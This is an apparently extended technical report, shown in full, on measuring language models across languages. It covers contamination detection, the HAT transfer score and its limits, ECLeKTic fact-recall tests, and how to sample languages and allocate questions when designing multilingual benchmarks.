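A STAMP flag shows that a model predicts the published wording unusually well, but not that it answers more questions correctly. Rastogi and colleagues trained a small model on four test sets that each appeared only once in 6.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and STAMP detected all four. But Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a test barely affected scores. The 45.5% for MGSM is a share of model-language pairs, so it doesn't mean that 45.5% of the problems leaked or that scores are 45.5% too high.

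Conversely, contamination can raise a model's score a lot without being detected. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen on Spanish questions raised its English MMLU score by 17.4 points, and none of the three existing detectors caught it.

Developers can estimate how many points contamination adds by removing the contaminated questions and scoring the model on the rest. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and found very little effect on its exam results. But the estimate covers only the contaminated questions OpenAI's search found, so any question GPT-4 had seen in translation would have stayed in the supposedly clean set.

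## Separating cross-lingual transfer from general ability

Swahili scores can rise from one model to the next even if the share of English ability that carries over stays the same. Suppose a developer replaces a model that scores 50% in English and 40% in Swahili with one that scores 80% and 64%. Swahili speakers get a much better product, but both models score 80% as high in Swahili as in English, so the whole improvement comes from the new model's greater general ability.

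Bajpai and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that real models mostly follow this pattern. They tested 20 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, on three benchmarks. Two were MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has 588 of MMLU-ProX's exam questions in each language, and the corrected version of MGSM. The third, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), asks about facts found in only one language's Wikipedia. On all three, accuracy in the target languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language (*R*² above 0.94).

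A high *R*² is easier to reach when the models differ as much as these, which ranged from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7. But the relationship also held for most individual languages. The main exceptions were Swahili, Telugu and Bengali on MGSM.

### How the usual measures react to general ability

Target accuracy is the average share of questions that a model answers correctly in the target languages. The transfer gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy. Goldman and colleagues added the transfer score, which takes the questions a model answers correctly in the source language and measures the share it also answers correctly in the target language.

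Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so Bajpai and colleagues used pass rates, the share of attempts that succeed. The table shows two invented models that try five questions, ten times each per language.

| Successful attempts out of ten | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, English | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Weaker model, Swahili | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 32% |
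| Stronger model, English | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Stronger model, Swahili | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64% |

On every question, each model's Swahili pass rate is 80% of its English pass rate, so the two models transfer equally well. The weaker model scores 40% in English and 32% in Swahili, and the stronger one scores 80% and 64%. Judged by Swahili accuracy alone, the stronger model looks better at transfer, but judged by the gap between the two languages, which is 16 points instead of 8, it looks worse.

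The transfer score changes too. With one attempt per question in each language, the weaker model gets an average of 2 questions right in English. Of those, an average of 1.2 are also right in the other language (0.5 × 0.4 for each of Q3 and Q4, and 1 × 0.8 for Q5), so its transfer score is 1.2/2, or 60%. For the stronger model, the same calculation gives 2.8/4, or 70%.

Even a model with perfect transfer can have a transfer score well below 100%. Suppose that its pass rate *s* on each question is the same in both languages, and that pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It gets a question right in the source language with probability *s*, and in both languages with probability *s*². Averaging over all questions gives

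transfer score = ∫*s*² d*s* / ∫*s* d*s* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

A model that answered the same English questions twice would repeat only two thirds of its correct answers, because some were lucky guesses. So the third it loses in another language is not caused by the change of language. A stronger model makes fewer lucky guesses, so its transfer score is higher even if it is no better at transferring knowledge between languages.

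### The HAT score

Bajpai and colleagues proposed the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, which compares models as if they all had the same mix of easy and hard questions in the source language. Let *S* and *T* be a model's pass rates on a question in the source and target languages. Then

target accuracy = ∫ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] *p*(*s*) d*s*

where E[*T* | *S* = *s*] is the average target pass rate on questions with source pass rate *s*, and *p*(*s*) is how common such questions are. General ability enters through *p*(*s*), because a stronger model has more questions with *s* near 1. HAT replaces *p*(*s*) with a uniform distribution:

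HAT = 2 ∫ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] d*s*

The factor of 2 gives perfect transfer a score of 1, since ∫*s* d*s* is 1/2.

To estimate the score, Bajpai and colleagues gave each model every question ten times per language and averaged the target pass rates over the target languages. They then fitted a line through the origin, *T* = *mS*, on the assumption that a model that never answers a question in the source language will not answer it in the others. With this line, the integral reduces to HAT = *m*, the slope, which least squares estimates as

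*m* = Σ*st* / Σ*s*²

For the weaker invented model, this is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. For the stronger one it is 2.8/3.5, which is also 0.8. The published scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, so both models would score 80.

With only one attempt per question, every *s* is 0 or 1 and the formula for *m* becomes the transfer score. HAT therefore mainly adds repeated attempts, and ten attempts do not completely remove the effect of luck. With perfect transfer and evenly spread pass rates, *n* attempts give a slope of about 2*n*/(2*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for one attempt and 0.95 for ten. The number of attempts mattered little in a check on Gemma 3 4B, whose HAT score on MGSM was 80.6 with five attempts, 82.6 with ten and 83.6 with twenty.

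Bajpai and colleagues' results include several pairs of models for which the measures disagree:

| Models compared | Benchmark | Target accuracy | Transfer gap | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | ECLeKTic | 18.0% and 25.4% | 1.6 and 2.4 points | 80.1 and 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | ECLeKTic | 44.5% and 60.5% | 6.4 and 8.0 points | 81.7 and 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B and 27B | MMLU-ProX-Lite | 14.2% and 39.4% | 2.7 and 6.4 points | 58.4 and 77.2 |

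The larger GPT-OSS model knows more of the facts in the source language, so its accuracy in the target language is also higher. Its transfer score is higher too, at 61.0 versus 53.5 for the smaller model, but the two models' HAT scores are too close to conclude that they differ in transfer.

The smaller of the two Gemma models has a small transfer gap because it does badly in every language, so comparing the gaps wrongly suggests that it transfers better than the larger one. The questions have up to ten answer options, so guessing gets about 10%, and a model that scores 17% in English can drop only about 7 points in other languages before it reaches chance.

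### What the fitted line leaves out

HAT can be low for a model that does equally well in all languages. On corrected MGSM, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.3 points higher on average in the other languages than in English, yet its HAT score was 86.0. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, its transfer gap was 0.6 points and its HAT score was 76.5. Haiku must have done better in English on some questions and better in the other languages on others, and these differences do not cancel out in the formula. HAT multiplies each target pass rate by the source pass rate, so a question that a model always fails in English adds nothing to the score, no matter how often the model solves it in Bengali.

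A low HAT score is therefore useful to know but doesn't necessarily show a loss of ability, since a model may get different questions right in each language rather than fewer. The assumption behind the line also fits poorly with *MultiLoKo*'s finding that models often answer local questions better in the local language than in English. ECLeKTic avoids much of this problem because its source language is the one in which the fact is best known, which isn't always English.

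On multiple-choice tests, the line should not start at the origin anyway, since a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) corrects a version of the transfer score for this:

corrected transfer = (share of source-correct questions also correct in the target − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, an uncorrected 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. HAT has no such correction.

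Bajpai and colleagues tested how much it matters to force each line through the origin by also fitting lines with a free intercept. The models' ranking hardly changed on ECLeKTic and MMLU-ProX-Lite, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97, but on MGSM the correlation was only 0.65. Strong models solve nearly every MGSM problem in English, which leaves few hard questions for estimating a slope. For at least a quarter of the models, the line through the origin predicted MGSM pass rates worse than a constant would have.

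The scores are also imprecise. Gemma 3 1B's HAT score on ECLeKTic was 48.2, with a 95% interval from 34.9 to 61.0. The intervals for the two GPT-OSS models were 74.7 to 85.3 and 77.9 to 86.1, so either model could be ahead by several points.

### Two reasoning benchmarks that are nearly solved

To look for progress over time, Bajpai and colleagues split the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. An algorithm then moved some newer models into the older group if this made two separate lines fit the accuracies better. They also published results for a strict split by date, calculated on held-out data.

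| Benchmark | Median HAT, older and newer group (adjusted split) | Median HAT, older and newer group (strict split) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected MGSM | 90 and 97 | 90.7 and 97.6 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 75 and 93 | 73.2 and 88.4 |
| ECLeKTic | no clear improvement | 65.2 and 75.0 |

They concluded from the adjusted split that the two reasoning benchmarks are nearly solved as tests of transfer, while progress on ECLeKTic has stalled. The first conclusion is well supported for the best models. Gemini 3 Flash had HAT scores of 99.6 on MGSM and 98.8 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. It still got about 18% of the MMLU-ProX-Lite questions wrong in the target languages, but it did no better in English.

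On ECLeKTic, the strict split shows a rise of almost ten points, so "stalled" is too strong. The rise is larger than on MGSM, although MGSM had less room to improve. The adjusted split also doesn't divide the models neatly by age. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the algorithm put Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the newest models, in the older group. Four of the seven models in the newer group were versions or settings of Gemini Flash.

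The groups also differ in openness as well as age. All eight older models have downloadable weights, while the newer ones include closed models from Google and Anthropic. In a comparison of more similar models, Gemma 4 26B scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, with 78.7 against 77.2 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and 63.9 against 63.8 on ECLeKTic.

Reasoning before answering made a larger difference. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score rose from 60.4 to 81.7 on ECLeKTic and from 88.9 to 97.5 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. More than 95% of its reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, although Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions first.

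Contamination could also account for some of the improvement. A newer model trained on the questions in several languages would have high pass rates in all of them, and its HAT score would be close to 100. Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish contamination from transfer.

Harder reasoning tasks still show gaps between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on algorithmic puzzles generated from human-checked templates, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the gaps it finds. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest gaps on average, and the gaps across models were largest in Tamil and Telugu. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. For a Claude 4.7 model in ten languages, it attributes 55.4% of the gap to the model itself, 34.5% to translation defects and 10.1% to faults in the automatic checking.

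### How ECLeKTic tests the recall of facts

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. When Goldman and colleagues built ECLeKTic, Meister had an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the 11 other language editions they used. A model that names him when asked in Japanese who Pitt's German voice actor is has probably transferred the fact from German.

For each of 12 languages, Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 Wikipedia articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in the other 11. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each. Annotators kept only questions about facts particular to the language and added any context foreign readers would need, such as specifying that a question about the television show *Survivor* meant the Israeli version. The final benchmark had 384 questions, each machine-translated into the other 11 languages and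 checked by humans.

The design assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the model's training data in that language. Goldman and colleagues could not check this directly, because the fact may appear on other websites. But they built a second version from more popular articles, and it ranked the eight models they tested in almost the same order.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, answering 41.6% of the questions correctly in both the source and the target language. Its transfer score was 65.0%. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the transfer score rose quickly with size up to 14 billion parameters and only about 7 points beyond that, while the overall score continued to improve. Larger models knew more facts in the source language but carried over only a slightly higher proportion of them.

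Arithmetic questions contain all the information that a model needs, whereas an ECLeKTic question requires it to find a fact in memory. To separate the two skills, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| What the prompt added to the question | Correct in both source and target language |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
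| The name of the source language | 41.4% |
| The source language and the article's title | 47.4% |
| The Wikipedia passage in the source language | 94.3% |

The model had little trouble reading a passage in one language and answering in another, but it had difficulty recalling the fact. Naming the right language and article helped only partly.

Script matters much more for recall than for reasoning. Averaged over all 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues' HAT scores on ECLeKTic were 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. On MGSM the difference was half a point, and on MMLU-ProX-Lite models did slightly better across scripts. Goldman and colleagues found that models transferred facts between Indonesian and the European languages about as well as they did among the European languages. Indonesian is unrelated to those languages but uses the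 Latin alphabet.

Names seem to be a large part of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) left the names in translated ECLeKTic questions as they were in the source language, which recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that two Gemini 2.0 models had lost when the questions were translated. But an unfamiliar spelling does not always prevent recall. Models correctly answered a question about the Indian hill of Pavagadh in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

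### Experiments with controlled training data

Training a model on invented facts avoids having to guess what it has seen in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made up 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added texts about the facts to the training data of small bilingual models, varying how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted

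accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and reported 100 × β_B/β_A, the value of seeing a fact in language B as a percentage of the value of seeing it in A. Like HAT, this ratio is meant to stay the same when a model simply gets better at learning facts in general.

The ratio averaged 0.9% over the two directions for an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters. It was 1.9% for an English–Russian model and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Almost nothing carried over between languages, even though learning two languages together slightly improved the models' general ability to predict text.

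Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that had the same words but separate sets of tokens. Facts did not transfer between the copies at all, so transfer can fail even without differences in grammar or culture. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representations, the ratio rose to 82.7%. This may help explain why script affects ECLeKTic results, because a German name often keeps its spelling, and so its tokens, in Indonesian but not in Japanese.

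These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and larger models seem to share more across languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about certain people and things from the data used to continue training a model. It reports a transfer score of 39.9% from English to Persian and concludes that some facts carried over but most did not.

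A model can answer incorrectly in the target language because it never learned the fact, rather than because it failed to transfer it from another language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates the two by identifying regional questions on which 23 models do no better than chance in either English or the original language. These questions are concentrated in particular countries, which suggests that the models lack the knowledge altogether. On other questions, models succeed in only one of the two languages, and the better language varies by model.

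### Missing knowledge or unsteady answers

Piratla and colleagues argue that most gaps in recall come from less consistent answers in the target language, rather than from facts the model cannot reach. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently answers in Hindi that the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established in 1992, which is correct according to the Hindi Wikipedia. Its answers in other languages were scattered around 1992, whereas they would have been unrelated guesses if the model could not reach the fact in those languages.

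If inconsistency is the problem, combining many answers should help. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time in Hindi and 40% in Hebrew, and no wrong Hebrew answer is as common as the right one. With one attempt per question, the gap would be 40 points, but the most common answer over many attempts would be right in both languages.

Piratla and colleagues took ten answers per question from five leading models of 2025. As they combined more answers, the results in the source and target languages moved closer together. They estimate that inconsistency is the main problem for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, and for about 95% on a version of MMLU whose answer options are in different languages.

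The 90% figure is not the share of the gap caused by inconsistency, because it includes questions that a model answers equally well, or equally badly, in both languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.9% in the source languages and 49.0% in the target languages, a gap of 10.9 points. If it could not access the facts needed for the other 10% of questions, those questions alone could account for nearly all of the gap. Questions whose answer is a year provide more direct evidence. For three of four models, combining answers left no statistically significant difference in accuracy, although a modest difference would be hard to detect with only about 70 such questions.

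Some of the remaining failures came from translation errors in the questions. One Chinese translation changed the name of the "Rock Basement" festival to "Rock Cellar", and the model's answers improved when it received the original name. Such errors lower target pass rates but not source pass rates, so they also make HAT scores too low.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, likewise found that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less text. But other experiments suggest that repeated attempts in the same language are not enough. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared several ways of answering ECLeKTic questions:

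| How the model answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| By choosing among 13 attempts in the language of the question | 50.6% |
| After reasoning in a language chosen for the fact's likely origin | 53.1% |
| By choosing among 13 attempts of that kind | 59.3% |

Repeated attempts helped, as Piratla and colleagues would expect, but a single attempt in a well-chosen language did better than 13 attempts in the language of the question. One Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. When the model reasoned in English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, which was plausible but wrong. When it reasoned in Spanish, it correctly named La Plata. A majority vote would not correct such an error if the model made the same guess every time.

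Even in arithmetic, majority voting can leave a large gap between languages. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) took eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B on 250 MGSM problems. The majority answer was right 75.4% of the time in English and 47.8% in Japanese. Using answers in other languages to choose among the Japanese ones raised the Japanese score to 66.3%. So the right answer was often among the eight Japanese answers but was not the most common, which random errors alone don't explain.

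Inconsistency also creates a problem for HAT's straight line. In Piratla and colleagues' model, the target language has the same favourite answer as the source language but with less certainty. If there are *k* possible answers and the wrong ones are equally likely, a source pass rate *s* gives a target pass rate of

*t* = 1 / (1 + (*k* − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^γ)

where γ is 1 if the model is equally certain in both languages and smaller if it is less certain in the target language. With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, source pass rates of 50%, 90% and 99% give target pass rates of 25%, 50% and 77%. The ratio of target to source rises from 0.50 to 0.78 while γ stays the same. A model that became more certain in English would therefore get a higher HAT score even if the loss of certainty between languages had not changed.

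## Designing a more reliable evaluation

Evaluation designers should start from the claim they want the result to support, because it determines which languages and tasks belong in the test. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, announced a five-year goal of enabling the 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI models to use AI tools in their own language and voice. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they also plan benchmarks to measure progress. A test of that goal would have to count people rather than languages, and it would have to include speech. Higher scores on MMMLU, a written exam in 14 languages besides English, would be weak evidence of progress towards the goal.

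Which languages an evaluation should represent, and how much each should count, depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model works regardless of a language's grammar, every language should count equally, however few people speak it. A bank that wants to know whether a chatbot works for its customers needs to test only the languages they speak, and may be able to test all of them.

*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms "universe", "frame" and "sample" from linguistics. The universe is every language a claim covers. The frame is the list researchers can choose from, such as the languages that have test data, and the sample is the set they test. A random sample supports conclusions about the frame, but extending them to the universe takes a further argument. If the frame is the roughly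 200 languages with a FLORES translation, even a perfect sample does not show how well a model performs in the thousands of other languages.

### Choosing languages by their grammar

Languages from different families can have similar grammars, so sampling across families, as researchers often do, does not guarantee a varied sample. Ploeger and colleagues found that for 32% of the languages in Grambank, a database of grammatical features, the language with the most similar grammar belongs to another family. They therefore select languages by grammar instead.

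They describe each language by 209 yes-or-no features and leave out languages for which more than a quarter of the features are missing. The distance between two languages is

*d* = √((209 / *m*) × number of features on which they differ)

where *m* is the number of features known for both. If linguists have described 150 features in both languages and the languages differ on 60 of them, the distance is √(209/150 × 60), or 9.1. The factor 209/*m* keeps poorly described languages from looking similar merely because there is less to compare.

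The team offers two ways to pick a sample from these distances. Both start with the language that has the largest total distance to all the others, then add the language furthest from it. After that, MaxSum adds whichever language has the largest total distance to those already chosen, while MaxMin adds the language whose nearest chosen neighbour is furthest away. Suppose the sample contains A and B. Language C is 9 from A and 1 from B, and language D is 4 from each. MaxSum adds C because its total distance is 10 and D's is 8, even though C is very similar to B. MaxMin adds D because its nearest chosen neighbour is 4 away, while C's is only 1 away. MaxSum therefore collects extreme cases, while MaxMin spreads the sample more evenly.

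To see whether such samples give better estimates, Ploeger and colleagues used Taxi1500, a test in which models sort Bible verses into six topics. It covers 1,506 of the languages in Grambank, so they could compare the average score over 20 languages with the average over all 1,506.

| Model | All 1,506 languages | 20 languages common in NLP papers | MaxSum | MaxMin | Random (mean of ten samples) |
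|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7 | 39.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| XLM-R Base | 11.0 | 56.8 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| XLM-R Large | 10.1 | 59.7 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 54.6 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 16.8 |

The 20 languages that appear most often in papers claiming typological diversity overstate XLM-R Base's average by 46 points. Grammar is probably not the main reason. XLM-R trained on text in about a hundred languages, which include most of the popular ones and few of the other 1,400. Guessing among six topics would get about 17%, so the model had almost no ability in most of these languages. (Averages below that level also suggest that the published figures, labelled accuracy, may be a stricter measure.)

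The results are much weaker evidence for choosing languages by grammar over choosing them at random. MaxMin missed the true average by between 0 and 3.5 points. Individual random samples typically missed by about as much, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.6 points. On a second test, translation into English from 89 languages in Latin script, the true average was 32.7 BLEU. The popular languages averaged 46.6, and MaxMin's selection averaged 31.5. Random samples spread over language families averaged 32.7 and varied by 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 for plain random samples. A random draw within families can therefore estimate the average well, and it has a known margin of error. MaxSum suits a search for failures because its averages were below the true average for every model.

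Choosing languages by grammar also helps when extending an existing benchmark. Ploeger and colleagues calculated that adding Movima, a language of Bolivia, to the question-answering set TyDiQA would raise its coverage of grammatical feature values from 88% to 93%. For three of five benchmarks, the best addition was Tariana, a language from a remote part of north-western Brazil. The team doesn't recommend adding Tariana to every benchmark, because speakers' needs and the supply of annotators matter too. When the team limited the choice to 17 languages for which people had offered to annotate data, the method selected Seri, a language of Mexico with no known relatives.

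### Dividing a budget of 12,000 questions

Suppose a team can use 12,000 questions in total and expects a model to get about 80% of them right. It could test 12 languages with 1,000 questions each or 120 languages with 100 each. The standard error of the model's score in one language is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion of questions it gets right and *n* is the number of questions in that language.

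The average over languages has another source of error, because a different draw of languages would give a different average. If the true scores have a standard deviation of σ across languages, and the team draws *k* languages at random and asks *N* questions in total, then

standard error of the average ≈ √(σ²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With σ at 15 points, the two plans compare as follows:

| | 12 languages | 120 languages |
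|---|---|---|
| Questions per language | 1,000 | 100 |
| Standard error for one language | 1.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error of the average | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |

For 12 languages, the choice of languages contributes 225/12, or 18.75, to the variance of the average, while the choice of questions contributes only 0.13. Adding more questions in the same 12 languages would therefore barely reduce the variance. The assumed standard deviation of 15 points between languages is realistic, at least for older models. On Taxi1500, XLM-R Base's averages over random samples of 20 languages had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which corresponds to about 13 points between single languages (2.9 × √20).

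The number of languages to test, and of questions to ask in each, depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A developer who wants to know how a model does across languages in general should test 120 languages. A hospital that needs to know whether the model works in Bengali would learn little from 100 Bengali questions, because the 95% confidence interval would extend about 8 percentage points on either side of the score.

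The formula assumes that each language has its own questions. If all 120 languages share the same 100 translated questions, an unusually easy set raises every score. In the extreme case, where each question is equally hard in every language, the second term becomes *p*(1 − *p*)/100 and the standard error of the average rises from 1.4 to about 4.2 points. A parallel test therefore needs more questions per language to match the precision of a test with separate questions for each language.

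The formula also doesn't apply to a sample chosen for variety. It describes how much the average would change from one random draw to the next, but MaxSum and MaxMin pick the same languages every time. MaxSum also favours unusual languages, which can bias its average, and dividing by a larger *k* does not remove that bias. A team that wants both to estimate an average and to search for failures can draw most of its languages at random, add a few unusual ones, and leave the additions out of the average.

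Chance affects the lowest scores most. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all 120 languages, the lowest of the 120 scores would still be around 70% with 100 questions per language, and readers might mistake that for a serious weakness in that language. A sensible remedy is to test in two rounds. With the same total of 12,000 questions, the team could ask 60 in each language, then 400 new ones in each of the 12 lowest-scoring languages. The second-round scores alone would have a standard error of about 2 points and would not be affected by bad luck in the first round. The standard error of the average over all 120 languages would rise only from 1.42 to 1.45 points.

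Developers also repeat evaluations many times while they build a model, so they look for small subsets of questions that predict the full result. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Wei, 2026) found that the methods that best preserve the ranking of models are not necessarily the best at showing where each model is weak. It proposes spreading the questions over groups of abilities and choosing them according to how earlier models answered them. On eight multilingual benchmarks, selecting 5% of the questions this way identified models' weakest areas better than selecting 10% with the best existing method. But this approach needs full results from earlier models, which don't exist for a new test in a rarely tested language.

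### Native questions with a small parallel set

Most multilingual test data is translated from English. In an audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the dataset-language combinations were translated from English, 36% were native and 8% were partly adapted. Among the languages with the least data, only about 20% of combinations were native.

Most questions in a test meant to show how useful a model is to speakers of a language should be native to that language. Comparing languages also requires some questions that are the same in all of them, but these need not all be written in English first. With 12 languages, writers in each could contribute 25 questions that make sense elsewhere, giving a parallel set of 300. A test with 1,000 questions per language would then have room for 700 native ones.

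A parallel set can be small because it compares languages question by question. Suppose a model scores about 80% in each of two languages and answers 15% of the questions correctly in one language but not the other. With 300 shared questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.15/300), or 2.2 points. With two separate sets of 300, the standard error would be 3.3 points, even if the sets were equally hard.

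Writing questions takes a moderate amount of time. *XTREME-UP* (Ruder, Clark and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a trained annotator needs 3 minutes to write a question about a passage, 4 minutes to translate a sentence and 44.5 minutes to transcribe a scanned page. At 3 minutes each, 12,000 questions take 600 hours. The estimates leave out training the annotators, preparing the material and checking the results, which a team has to repeat in every language.

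### Checks by speakers, and questions that stay private

Speakers of each language should read the questions before anyone uses them. The repair of MGSM mainly checked questions that models got wrong, but speakers should also check a random sample of those that models get right.

Evaluators also need to check the scoring. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that exact matching suits English better than languages in which a word has many forms, and that language models acting as judges often disagree with people, particularly in low-resource languages and on culturally specific questions. A judge that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can make a model's performance look uneven when it isn't. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both English and Amharic, but the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct English answers and 10% of correct Amharic ones, the scores will be 78.4%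 and 72%. To estimate this error, evaluators could have speakers of each language grade a few hundred answers, then compare their marks with the judge's.

Readers also need to know who did the checking. Of the 51 benchmarks in the audit, eight describe the annotators' backgrounds and 17 report their pay.

Contamination is easier to prevent than to detect. A team can publish some questions as examples and keep the rest private. If it divides the questions at random, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. With 500 public and 500 private questions in one language, the standard error of the difference in scores is 2.5 points, so only a large difference would be clear. Pooling the results from 12 languages reduces the standard error to 0.7 points.

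Private questions don't stay private indefinitely, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite proposals to encrypt published test data and to require developers to let evaluators exclude submitted questions from training. Replacing some of the questions each year also helps, but the new ones may be harder or easier. Running last year's models on this year's questions would show how much of a change in scores comes from the questions rather than the models. If a developer has withdrawn an older model, evaluators can instead compare its past scores with the new model's on the questions that remain in the test.

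### Estimating scores in languages without tests

Good tests in thousands of languages would cost more than any plausible budget allows. Uppadhyay and colleagues mention performance prediction as an alternative, citing *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, a 2022 paper by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues. Researchers generally start with languages in which they have tested a model and fit a formula that predicts the model's score from known facts, such as how much text exists in the language and how similar it is to English. They then use the formula to estimate scores in languages without tests.

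The likely error in such a prediction depends on how well those facts explain the scores. The size of a language's Wikipedia has a correlation of about 0.8 with mBERT's scores on most XTREME tasks, which leaves about 36% of the variation in scores unexplained. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is 15 × √0.36, or 9 points, and a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. That is precise enough to predict that a model will score higher in German than in Wolof, but not to decide whether it is ready for use in Wolof.

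Researchers can check a formula that predicts scores in untested languages by fitting it without some of the tested languages and then predicting their scores. They should leave out whole language families, since Dutch scores are easy to predict from German ones. The error is probably still larger in untested languages, because most of them have less text than any language used to fit the formula.

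In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) suggest the simpler approach of measuring how well a model translates from English into each language. They had 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters translate sentences from three collections, scored the translations with seven automatic metrics, and compared these scores with the models' scores on nine benchmarks.

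The correlations were high for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The medians were 0.87 to 0.91 with measures that use neural networks to judge meaning, and 0.79 with BLEU, which compares wording. Issaka and colleagues based their headline figures on Phi-4 alone because its results were stable, but they report that the pattern holds for models of all sizes. Each correlation is across languages for a single model, so it shows which languages a model is weak in rather than which model is better.

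The link was strongest for general skills. These are Phi-4's median correlations over all the translation measures and collections:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU | Academic questions in African languages | 0.92 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.87 |
| Belebele | Reading | 0.83 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 0.72 |
| AfriXNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, in African languages | 0.72 |
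| INCLUDE | Local exams | 0.62 |

Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Belebele's correlation with translation scores was 0.94 across 115 languages with the best-fitting measure, but its passages come from FLORES-200, one of the translation collections, so both tests use the same text. Issaka and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations cover as few as three languages, and that AfriMMLU's high figure is partly due to how few languages it covers. The measures based on meaning may also work badly in languages on which they had little training, and would then produce low scores where the model happens to be weak anyway.

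The proxy is poor for local knowledge. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the proxy have a typical error of 5 points at a correlation of 0.94 and 12 points at a correlation of 0.62. INCLUDE's questions differ between languages, so differences in difficulty would lower the correlation even for a perfect proxy. But there is also reason to expect a weak link, since a model can translate a sentence about Lithuanian traffic law without knowing the law.

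Nobody knows yet whether translation quality is a reliable proxy for performance on other tasks in languages that have no other tests. The closest evidence comes from African languages, and it is mixed. Scores from SSA-COMET, a translation measure designed for African languages, correlated at only 0.42 with AfriXNLI scores when the sentences came from FLORES-200. Issaka and colleagues expect their approach to allow quick assessment of thousands of languages, but it scores each translation against a human one, and their datasets cover about 200 languages. Adding a language means paying a translator, who can translate 120 sentences in eight hours according to the estimate in XTREME-UP.

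Translation scores can still help a team decide which languages to examine first. To find out how far to trust those scores, the team could pick a few untested languages at random, write short tests directly in each one, and compare the results with the predictions from the translation scores.

### Harder tasks, in several steps or in speech

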